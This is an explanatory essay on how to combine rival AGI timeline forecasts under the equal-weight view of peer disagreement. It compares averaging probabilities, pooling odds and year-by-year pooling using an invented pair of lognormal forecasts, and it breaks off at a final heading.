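# Combining short and long AGI timeline forecasts with equal weight

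## Two rival forecasts and what splitting the difference could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost everything a person can do. An AGI timeline forecast is a set of probabilities for when it will arrive. Informed people publish forecasts that lie many years apart. If a forecaster has no independent reason to think someone who disagrees this much is a worse judge, the disagreement is some reason to revise. A well-known view in philosophy is that each of the two should move halfway towards the other. Halfway is easy to find between two single probabilities, but a timeline forecast is a whole curve of probabilities, and two curves have several halfway points. These differ in their middle date, their spread, their number of peaks and the probability they assign to any given year.

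### Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that they mainly disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to his summary, Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

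In the conversation itself, the figures refer to a different event. Erdil discusses a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, the better AIs improve it further, and the loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and says that Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Three years from the recording is late 2029, about eleven months after the cut-off in the summary. Patel then asks Kokotajlo about "extreme superintelligence" within the next few years, again giving Kokotajlo's figure as more than 50%. Kokotajlo mostly talks instead about the full automation of AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. In his summary, Patel also gives 2040 as Erdil's median for "full automation", without specifying what would be automated.

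Averaging Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 gives 2033 or 2034, but the two dates are for different events. Kokotajlo's is for the end of human AI research and Erdil's is for the end of possibly all human work, so the average forecasts neither. Erdil's own two forecasts also concern different events. He can consistently hold that a software-only singularity by late 2029 is unlikely and that full automation by 2040 is as likely as not, since full automation could also arrive without a software-only singularity.

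The AI Futures Project is more careful than most about saying which event it has in mind. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) set out a ladder of milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The working test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
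- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) stands as far above the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, with the range reflecting differences among themselves. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how fast Anthropic was now making progress. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model's earlier distributions had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November.

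*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also explains that the group now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before, and some of them were assuming the opposite of what their supplementary material implied. If Erdil's 2040 forecast allows for regulation or a pause, it measures something different from a forecast that excludes both, even if the milestone is the same.

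The date someone forecasts can depend heavily on how they define the milestone. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, estimates that for someone with timelines of a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date by which machines could do any task better than people, without human help, was 2047. The median date by which machines could take over every job completely was 2116, though many readers would take the two for the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people may be dating when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with certain capabilities, the point of no return, and the death of everyone.

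Mowshowitz and AI Futures also disagree about SAR in 2027. He puts its probability below 50%, but not far below, while AI Futures considers it likely. Both forecasts concern the same milestone and year, so they can be averaged if they also make the same assumption about slowdowns.

### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline forecast divides 100 percentage points among future years, with some perhaps set aside for "never". Each year's share is the probability that the milestone arrives in that year. If the forecast uses periods much shorter than a year, the shares trace a smooth curve called the density. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives in that period. The running total up to a date, called the cumulative probability, is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead of the AI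 Futures Project gave AC a cumulative probability of 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The median is the date when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Halstead's median must therefore fall before January 2030. The mode is the peak of the probability density, and the modal year is the year with the largest share of the probability. An 80% interval runs from the date when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%.

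Timeline forecasts usually have a long right tail, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can take decades longer than anyone expects. At the end of December 2025, Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, put the 10th percentile of his AC forecast at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median was five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. A reader who heard only "2032" would not have known that Lifland saw a 10% chance of arrival within eighteen months and the same chance of a wait of about sixty years or more. He has since moved to much earlier dates. On the same day in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, but he left a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

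A single date also doesn't show whether it is a mode or a median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then many readers had taken the title as a confident prediction. When the group published new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a large retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the reports had compared an old mode with new medians, or with the output of the model at its median settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 instead adds about a year to the apparent change, all of it due to the skew in the forecast, which put the mode earlier than the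 median.

One can read such a curve by fixing a year and asking for the probability of arrival by then, or by fixing a probability and asking for the year. If a forecaster has a settled curve in mind, the two answers must agree, but the 2023 survey found huge differences depending on which question was asked. This makes combining two forecasts awkward, because one can average either the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability.

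### The equal-weight view

Epistemic peers, as the term is used here, are people who consider each other as likely as themselves to be right on a question before they learn that they disagree about it. On the equal-weight view, each should then give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of two friends who study the same statistics on whether the death penalty deterred crime and reach opposite conclusions. Each should give the two assessments equal weight and think himself no more likely than his friend to be right. Otherwise, Elga argues, a person could conclude that he was the better judge merely by noting their disagreements and blaming most of them on the other person.

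The standard numerical form of splitting the difference comes from Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*. Peers who discover that they disagree about a claim should each adopt the simple average of their credences, or probabilities, for it. If one is at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, both move to 0.5. Cohen argues that the peers have the same evidence and reason from it equally well, so neither should give an opinion extra weight just because it is their own. Either may still discount the other's opinion on independent grounds, such as evidence that the other is insincere or reasoning worse than usual that day. But going through the original argument again and reaching the same answer doesn't entitle either peer to conclude that the other made a mistake.

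Thomas Kelly, whom Cohen is answering, objects to this view. He argues that if the evidence supports one peer's opinion and not the other's, the first has less reason to move. Cohen replies that the peer who is right has no evidence that he is. Elga himself grants that the view seems to lead to spinelessness, since on most hard questions one's peers are spread over every available position, but he thinks the charge ultimately fails.

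The view also gives little guidance on who counts as a peer. Elga assumes that you count your friend as a peer, rightly or wrongly, and says he has no substantive answer to how one should rate an adviser. AGI forecasters would be hard to rate because there are no past AGI arrivals to check their forecasts against, and their evidence overlaps only in part. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. Cohen accepts that no two people ever share exactly the same evidence, and requires only that neither be clearly better placed.

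Two peers who agree to weight their forecasts equally must still choose what to average, such as their probabilities or their dates. Suppose one is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the other is certain of 2040. If they average their probabilities, they get a 50% chance of 2030, a 50% chance of 2040 and no chance of any year in between. If they average their dates, they become certain of 2035, a year both had ruled out.

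A defender of Cohen's formula could answer that it already covers forecast curves, because each curve can be split into claims of the form "the milestone arrives by the end of such a year" and the two peers' probabilities averaged for each claim. This is a natural reading, but Cohen's argument does not require it. Symmetry rules out favouring one peer over the other, but it allows every rule that treats the two alike.

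In his example, the simple average of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds both give 0.5. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is even odds, or 0.5. The two methods give different answers when the peers' differing probabilities are not symmetric around 0.5. For peers at 0.9 and 0.5, the simple average is 0.7, while the odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 have a geometric mean of 3 to 1, or 0.75.

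Cohen also argues from accuracy that a peer's different credence is evidence that moving one's own towards it would bring one closer to the truth. Unlike a single number, a curve can move towards another in many ways, and some of these produce intermediate curves that resemble neither original.

### The worked pair

An invented example lets us compare ways of splitting the difference without confusion over definitions. Two forecasters agree on one milestone, its definition and the background conditions, and each considers the other a peer. Each forecasts the number of years from the end of 2026 to the milestone with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The early forecast has a median of 3 years (the end of 2029), and the late forecast has a median of 12 years (the end of 2038).

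The natural scale for such forecasts is log-years, the natural logarithm of the number of years from now, on which going from one year to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and one unit corresponds to multiplying or dividing the wait by about 2.7. For a median of m years and a standard deviation of σ log-years, the cumulative probability after t years is

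F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, a factor of 3.6 each way. That makes the 80% interval 0.8 to 10.8 years for the early forecast and 3.3 to 43 years for the late one.

| Milestone arrives by the end of | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 0.6% |
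| 2029 | 50% | 8% |
| 2031 | 70% | 19% |
| 2036 | 89% | 43% |
| 2046 | 97% | 70% |

Both curves are skewed to the right, so the mode, median and mean of each fall on different dates. The early forecast has its modal year in 2028, its median at the end of 2029 and its mean, the probability-weighted average date, at the end of 2031. The late forecast has its modal year in 2031, its median at the end of 2038 and its mean late in 2046. Because the late forecast's mode and the early forecast's mean both fall in 2031, comparing those two dates would hide the disagreement between the forecasts.

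Neither curve represents a real person's forecast, including Kokotajlo's or Erdil's. The curves are also less extreme than some real forecasts. In a lognormal, the 90th percentile exceeds the median by the same factor as the median exceeds the 10th percentile. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast, the 90th percentile was nine times as far away as the median, but the median was only about four times as far away as the 10th percentile. A lognormal also assigns no probability to AGI never arriving.

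Some of the differences between combining rules depend on how sure the forecasters are, so the example needs two variants with the same medians. In the narrow pair, both standard deviations are 0.5, and the 80% intervals shrink until they no longer overlap, to 1.6–5.7 years for the early forecast and 6.3–22.8 years for the late one. These two forecasters contradict each other, whereas the original two differ mainly in which dates they emphasize. In the unequal pair, the early forecaster has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the late forecaster keeps the standard deviation of 1, so equal weight may mean something different for the confident early forecast than for the less certain late one.

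There are four main ways to combine two forecasts. The forecasters can average their probabilities for each year, which gives a linear pool, or mixture. The AI Futures Project uses a weighted version of this to merge its own extrapolation methods. They can pool their odds by taking, for each year, the geometric mean of their odds that the milestone arrives by then. They can average their dates at each level of cumulative probability, such as the two 10% dates or the two medians, which is called quantile averaging or Vincentization. Or each can treat the other's forecast as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule, estimating how likely a peer would be to announce that forecast if the milestone were due in, say, 2028, 2035 or 2060.

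## The case for averaging the probabilities

Suppose someone reading the early and late forecasts is convinced that one of the two forecasters is worth trusting, has no idea which, and so gives each a 50% chance. If the early forecaster is the one to trust, the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If it is the late forecaster, the chance is 8%. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is the sum of the chances under each possibility, weighted by how likely that possibility is. Here that is half of 50% plus half of 8%, or 29%. The same sum applies to every other date, so the whole curve has to be

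F(t) = ½ F_early(t) + ½ F_late(t)

Averaging the probabilities gives a linear pool, or mixture, a method that *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces back at least to 1961. Anyone who accepts the premise about trust but rejects the mixture breaks the rules of probability.

| Milestone arrives by the end of | Early forecast | Late forecast | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 0.6% | 7% |
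| 2029 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 2031 | 70% | 19% | 44% |
| 2036 | 89% | 43% | 66% |
| 2046 | 97% | 70% | 83% |

The mixture's median is 6 years, at the end of 2032. The early forecaster gives a 76% probability of AGI by then, and the late forecaster gives 24%. The mixture's 80% interval runs from 1.2 to 29 years, or from early 2028 to about the end of 2055. Its most likely year is 2028, as in the early forecast, and its mean falls in 2039.

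Averaging is just as easy to apply to a single real disagreement. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, so the average is at least 30–35%.

### What it means for a forecast to be right

Elga first states the equal-weight view for judgments that are simply true or false. Two friends watch a horse race, and one becomes confident that Horse A won while the other becomes confident that Horse B did. On this view, each should now think there is a 50% chance that they were right. A timeline distribution isn't simply true or false. If AGI arrives in 2033, the date will be well inside both forecasters' 80% intervals, and neither will have been proved wrong.

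One could define being right as being more accurate. Cohen measures the accuracy of a credence by its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. But on that measure, the higher of two credences is more accurate exactly when the claim is true. Someone who thinks two peers are equally likely to be more accurate about whether AGI will arrive by 2029 must therefore give that claim a probability of 50%. The same goes for 2027 and 2046, whatever the peers have said, and no sensible forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by each of those dates. So peers can be equally accurate on average over many questions, but they can't be equally likely to be more accurate on every claim about AGI, and Cohen's own argument from accuracy doesn't require them to be.

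A better definition comes from what Elga says about experts. To treat an adviser as an expert on some subject is to adopt the adviser's probabilities on learning them:

P(H | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H)

A timeline forecaster can count as "right" if you would adopt their curve on learning that they were the one to trust. Equal weight then means giving the early and late forecasters each a 50% chance of being right in this sense, so your probability of AGI by any date is the average of theirs. This also supports Cohen's simple average in a way that symmetry alone can't, since pooling the odds treats the two peers just as evenly.

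The definition depends on three strong assumptions, which Alex Mennen lists in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the other experts' numbers add nothing to those, and you can't tell who the good expert is even after seeing all the numbers. The second assumption fails if each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In Mennen's example, a claim starts at 50%, and two experts gather independent evidence and each end up at 25%. Together their evidence should bring the probability down to 10%, but any average of their forecasts is 25%.

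Elga also warns that the equal-weight view does not always mean averaging your probabilities with your adviser's. You may consider someone a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Similarly, someone might trust Kokotajlo more on how AI companies do research and Erdil more on how quickly an economy can automate. Giving their probability curves equal weight makes sense only if they are peers on the overall question of when the milestone arrives.

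### Probabilities that add up

Mennen's main objection to the rival rule, averaging the logarithms of the odds (equivalently, taking their geometric mean), is that it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome one third, so the total is 100%.

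The gap is larger for the worked pair of forecasts. Their medians, the ends of 2029 and 2038, divide the future into three periods. The early forecaster gives these periods 50%, 42% and 8%, and the late forecaster gives them 8%, 42% and 50%. Pooling the odds separately for each period gives 23%, 42% and 23%, which is 12 percentage points short of 100% in total. Averaging the probabilities gives 29%, 42% and 29%, which add up to 100%.

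Pooling only the odds of arrival *by* each date, then subtracting to get the probabilities for the periods in between, avoids the shortfall. The total is then 100%, but the middle period gets 54%, although both forecasters gave it 42%. Averaging the probabilities leaves any probability the forecasters agree on unchanged, whether it refers to one year, a decade or everything after 2100.

One reader of Mennen's post suggested rescaling the pooled numbers so that they sum to 100%. Mennen objected that the probability of A would then depend on which other outcomes the experts had considered. It would be 32.5% if they had considered only A and 33.3% if they had also considered B and C, even though nobody had learned anything about A.

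A harder objection to answer is that averaging almost ignores differences between small probabilities. The late forecaster gives AGI a 0.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the mixture comes out at 7%. If the late forecaster had said 0.06%, the mixture would still be about 7%. A commenter on the same post gave a lottery as a counterexample. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

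Another commenter agreed that averaging is a mistake there and that something like a trimmed median would do far better, but only because we already know roughly what the odds of a lottery are. If the question were instead whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within the year, nine people might estimate one in a hundred million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the outlier is the one to trust. In the post itself, Mennen argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. If one expert gives a disaster a 3% chance and another gives it one in a billion, the chance that the first has good reasons matters far more to a planner than the exact size of the second number.

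That seems right, but it doesn't show that extreme numbers are uninformative. A forecaster who says 0.06% instead of 0.6% may well know something. Averaging the probabilities discards this information because it is based on the premise that there is a 50% chance the early forecaster is the one to trust, however confident the late one sounds.

### How much wider the forecast becomes

Picture the mixture as a coin toss that selects a forecast, followed by a random draw of a date from that forecast. The date's distance from the mixture's mean is the sum of two parts. One is its distance from the mean of the selected forecast, and the other is the distance between that mean and the mixture's, which is half the gap between the two forecasts' means. Square the sum and take the average. The first part contributes the forecasts' own variances and the second contributes a quarter of the squared gap.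 The cross term disappears because, within each forecast, distances above and below the mean cancel out. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the result is

variance of the mixture = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

which is the equal-weight case of a formula that Wang and colleagues give for any number of forecasts.

In log-years, the means of the worked pair are ln 3 and ln 12. The gap between them is ln 4, or 1.39, and a quarter of its square is 0.48. Averaging the probabilities therefore gives a variance of 1 + 0.48 = 1.48 and a standard deviation of 1.22, compared with 1 for each forecaster. Only about a third of the variance comes from the disagreement, and the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. In the narrow pair, where each standard deviation is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, and two thirds of it comes from the disagreement.

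In relative terms, the mixture's 80% interval is wider than either forecast's: its end is 23 times as far away as its beginning, compared with 13 times for each of the two forecasts. In years, it is narrower than the late forecast's, at 28 years rather than 40. A late forecaster who switches to the mixture therefore puts less probability on the distant future and is less certain that AGI won't arrive soon.

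In the unequal pair, where only the early forecaster is so confident, the mixture's median is 4.8 years (October 2031), not 6. The early forecaster gives a 92% chance that the milestone will have arrived by 6 years, and the late forecaster gives 24%. These average to 58%, so the mixture passes 50% before 6 years. Equal weights can still bring the median closer to the more confident forecaster's.

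In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His two reasons match the two terms of the variance formula. The first is disagreement. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, although by definition this happens about half the time. The second is that many of the experts are very unsure. Kokotajlo, a leading figure on the short side, then had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

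Ord also discusses forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The three curves had similar shapes, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot despite very different medians. Ord remarks in passing that one "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of them, but his argument supports breadth more than any particular way of getting it. His own forecast, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. That interval begins at about the same point as the late forecast's and ends more than twice as far out.

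Ord noted that after 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier. Within weeks of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's forecast was moving earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because recent models were continuing a fast trend in the length of coding tasks they could complete. The distribution Ord showed had a 27% chance of expert-level AI by its peak in 2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues were giving a 35–65% chance of reaching a very similar milestone before 2028. A mixture of the three experts' 2023 curves would now include at least one forecast that its maker has abandoned.

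### One peak or two

A mixture of a short and a long timeline often has only one peak, rather than one for each camp. If the two forecasts are bell curves with equal weights and the same standard deviation, the mixture has a single peak, halfway between their means, if and only if the means are at most two standard deviations apart (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017, *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*).

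A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards further out. If the two centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint between them is more than one from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a valley. If the centres are closer, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has a peak.

In log-years, the worked pair's means are 1.39 standard deviations apart, so the mixture has one peak, at 6 years. With spreads this broad, the mixture would have two peaks only if the medians differed by a factor of more than 7.4, for example 3 years and 23 years. The narrow pair's means are 2.77 standard deviations apart. Their mixture has peaks at about 3.1 and 11.6 years, and its density at 6 years is a quarter lower than at either peak.

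If one plots the narrow mixture against calendar years, the second peak disappears. These are the probabilities for single years:

| Year | Narrow mixture |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 9.7% |
| 2029 | 14.7% |
| 2030 | 11.4% |
| 2031 | 7.7% |
| 2032 | 5.7% |
| 2033 | 4.8% |
| 2034 | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 4.2% |
| 2036 | 4.1% |
| 2037 | 3.8% |

The numbers drop steeply until about 2033 and then almost level off, leaving a shoulder where the late forecaster's peak was.

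This happens because a step of a given size in log-years covers more calendar years the further away it is, four times as many around 12 years from now as around 3. The late forecaster's half of the probability is therefore spread over four times as many years, and its hump is a quarter as high. Changing from log-years to years means dividing the density by t. For two lognormals with the same spread, this affects the number of peaks in the same way as changing the weights from 50:50 to 80:20, in proportion to 12 and 3, and keeping the gap between the bell curves the same.

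Ray and Lindsay (2005) point out in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* that lopsided weights tend to suppress the smaller peak. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) has a very similar example, in which the means are three standard deviations apart and a second peak appears once the smaller component has a weight of about 20%. The narrow pair's means are 2.77 standard deviations apart, so its smaller component would need a weight of about 28%, but it has only 20%. But if both forecasters had a standard deviation of 0.46 instead of 0.5, the calendar plot would just barely have a second peak. For forecasts as broad as the original pair to produce a second peak, one median would have to be almost fifty times the other, such as 3 years and 150 years.

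A published curve with one peak does not show that the people behind it agree. Ray and Lindsay make the same point about populations: a single-peaked distribution may come from two normally distributed groups or from one group whose distribution has an unusual shape.

### Averaging thousands of curves

The largest use of this rule on AI timelines is the 2023 survey of AI researchers described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,714 respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of arrival by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible right-skewed curve, to each person's three answers and then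 took the mean of all the cumulative curves, which is a linear pool with equal weight on every respondent.

The pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, compared with a median of 2060 in the previous year's survey. The answers date from October 2023, but they still show how such a pool behaves. An early 10% date can come from a minority. If one in five respondents had given a 50% chance by 2027 and the rest had given none, the pool would also have reached 10% that year. The median was 17 years for people asked to name years and 34 for people asked for probabilities. The pooled median was 24 years, which happens to be the geometric mean of the two, as 6 is the geometric mean of 3 and 12 in the worked pair.

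Adding respondents does not make a linear pool narrower. Grace and colleagues warn that the confidence band around their 2023 curve is thinner than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because opinions converged. The larger sample let them estimate the average forecast more precisely, but that forecast was no less uncertain.

Economists use the method too. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes equal-weight mixtures of its members' probabilities for inflation and growth. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights are hard to beat, largely because estimating better weights introduces errors. They also warn that a mixture can be too wide if the individual forecasts were already well calibrated.

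### A forecast that nobody holds

A common complaint about the mixture is that it doesn't match anyone's opinion. In Mennen's example, the average favours no single outcome, although each of the three experts does. In the worked pair, one forecaster expects AGI around 2029 and the other around 2038, but the mixture has a median of 2032, which neither proposed.

Almost any compromise produces a probability that neither side held at first. In Elga's example, two friends are each confident that a different horse won a race, and after learning that they disagree, both move to 50:50. That probability reflects their uncertainty about which of them is mistaken, not a third theory of the race. Someone who averages the two AGI forecasts is in the same position, and can use the early forecaster's reasoning to think through one half of the probability and the late forecaster's to think through the other.

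The complaint is stronger against using the median alone. In the narrow pair, the mixture's median is the end of 2032, which falls between the two 80% intervals. The early forecaster is 92% sure that AGI will have arrived by then, and the late forecaster is 92% sure that it won't have. "Around 2032" would poorly describe what either of them expects, or the mixture itself.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2032, someone who holds the mixture and updates the weights along with the curves will give the late forecast more weight. That weight rises from 50% to 92% in the narrow pair, and from 50% to 76% in the original pair, where the early forecaster had always allowed for a long wait.

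## The case for pooling the odds

Averaging the probabilities gives almost the same result whether the late forecaster gives AGI a 0.6% or a 0.06% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Pooling the odds makes the result more sensitive to that difference. The early forecaster's 14% is odds of 0.157 to 1, and the late forecaster's 0.6% is odds of 0.0065 to 1. Their geometric mean is 0.032 to 1, a probability of about 3%. If the late forecaster says 0.06%, the result drops to 1%.

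### Small probabilities as evidence

Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it one in 1,000. If stronger information had led the insider to say one in 10,000, the combined forecast should be noticeably lower. Pooling the odds lowers it from 1% to 0.3%, whereas averaging the probabilities leaves it at 5%. This is a common argument for pooling the odds, but it assumes the insider is better informed than the outsider. Anyone who knew that would give the insider more weight under any rule, so the example does little to show how to combine forecasts from equally informed peers.

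*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an argument for pooling the odds that doesn't depend on an insider. It assumes only that the experts are calibrated, which means that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. If one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the first forecast implies very strong evidence against the outcome, while the second is no evidence either way. The combined forecast should therefore lean heavily against the outcome. Pooling the odds gives about 3%, while averaging the probabilities gives about 25%.

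The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a person's odds by the strength of the new evidence, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale. If both experts started at 50%, the first has found evidence of 999 to 1 against the outcome and the second has found none. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that averaging their log odds gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength. In this case, that is about 32 to 1 against.

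Mennen's two experts at 25% had each found different evidence, so they should have added it together. Averaging is right when the evidence is shared. In Neyman's example, two people forecast a coin of unknown bias. Each starts at 50%, sees one flip come up heads and moves to two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at two thirds, but if they saw different flips, it should rise to three quarters. AGI forecasters read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so averaging is more reasonable for them than for two people with separate evidence.

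A small probability can also come from ignorance. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen imagines two experts forecasting the next 20 flips of a coin. The first gives each of the million or so possible sequences the same tiny chance, while the second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's probability for that sequence is more extreme, but the second expert is the one claiming to know something remarkable. Pooling the odds gives the sequence about 0.03%, while averaging the probabilities gives it 5%. Similarly, a forecaster might give each year of the next century a 1% chance of being when AGI arrives, without having evidence against any of them.

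A commenter on the same post described a simulation in which more extreme forecasts tend to be better informed. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down until the event is settled. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports it accurately, but nobody knows who looked last. Later looks tend to produce more extreme reports. Averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities over a wide range of settings. So the argument from small probabilities works if forecasters start from similar expectations and move away from them only as they learn more. People start from very different expectations about AGI, which makes a low probability harder to interpret.

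Neyman and Roughgarden also give an argument that doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. It compares pooling the odds with picking one of the two forecasters at random and trusting them. Suppose a forecast's penalty is its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For arrival by the end of 2029, the early forecaster says 50% and the late forecaster 8%. Picking one at random gives an average penalty of 1.59 if AGI arrives by then and 0.39 if it doesn't. Pooling the odds gives 23%, which lowers the penalty by 0.13 in both cases. No other number guarantees as large an improvement. The plain average of 29% lowers the penalty by much more if AGI arrives by then, but by only 0.05 if it doesn't.

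If the penalty is squared error, the plain average is the best rule by the same test, and it improves on a random pick by 0.04 whatever happens. Neyman and Roughgarden accept that the choice of rule should depend on the penalty. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% forecast matters a lot under log loss but very little under squared error, so this argument will mostly persuade people who already care about that difference.

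### Two ways to pool a curve

For a single yes-or-no question, there is only one way to pool the odds. For a whole timeline there are two, and people often confuse them. The first is the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the two densities at every date and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

f(t) = c √(f_early(t) × f_late(t))

The second takes the odds that the milestone has arrived by a given year, pools them, and repeats this for every year:

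F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = √( F_early(t) / (1 − F_early(t)) × F_late(t) / (1 − F_late(t)) )

The logarithmic pool and the year-by-year version both produce a proper timeline distribution. The logarithmic pool is rescaled to sum to 100%, while the year-by-year version needs no rescaling. Each forecaster's odds of arrival by a given date never fall as the date moves later, so the pooled odds never fall either.

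The logarithmic pool of the worked pair is a lognormal with a median of 6 years, the geometric mean of 3 and 12, and the original standard deviation of 1. Its 80% interval is 1.7–21.6 years. In log-years, each forecast is a bell curve, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola. The pool takes the geometric mean of the two densities, which means averaging their logarithms. The average of two equally steep parabolas is a parabola of the same steepness, with its peak halfway between theirs. Doing the calculation in calendar years gives the same curve.

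Pooling the odds year by year also gives a median of 6 years. The forecasters give AGI a 76% and a 24% chance of arriving by then, which are odds of a little over 3 to 1 for and the same odds against, so they cancel out. The mixture has the same median because the two probabilities also average 50%. The two methods give the same median for any two curves, because two probabilities average 50% exactly when their odds are reciprocals. The year-by-year version has an 80% interval of 1.8–20.3 years, slightly narrower in relative terms than either forecaster's own.

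| Milestone arrives by the end of | Mixture | Logarithmic pool | Pooled odds, year by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 2029 | 29% | 24% | 23% |
| 2031 | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| 2036 | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| 2046 | 83% | 89% | 90% |

In this example, the two versions differ from each other by at most about a percentage point. Both differ more from the mixture, mostly at the ends, where the mixture puts more probability on very early and very late arrival.

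Disagreement between the forecasters does not widen the logarithmic pool. If the late forecaster's median were 300 years instead of 12, the pool's median would be 30 years and its 80% interval would run from 8 to 108 years, still a factor of 13. A reader could not tell from that curve that the forecasters' medians differed by a factor of 100.

### Equal weight without equal pull

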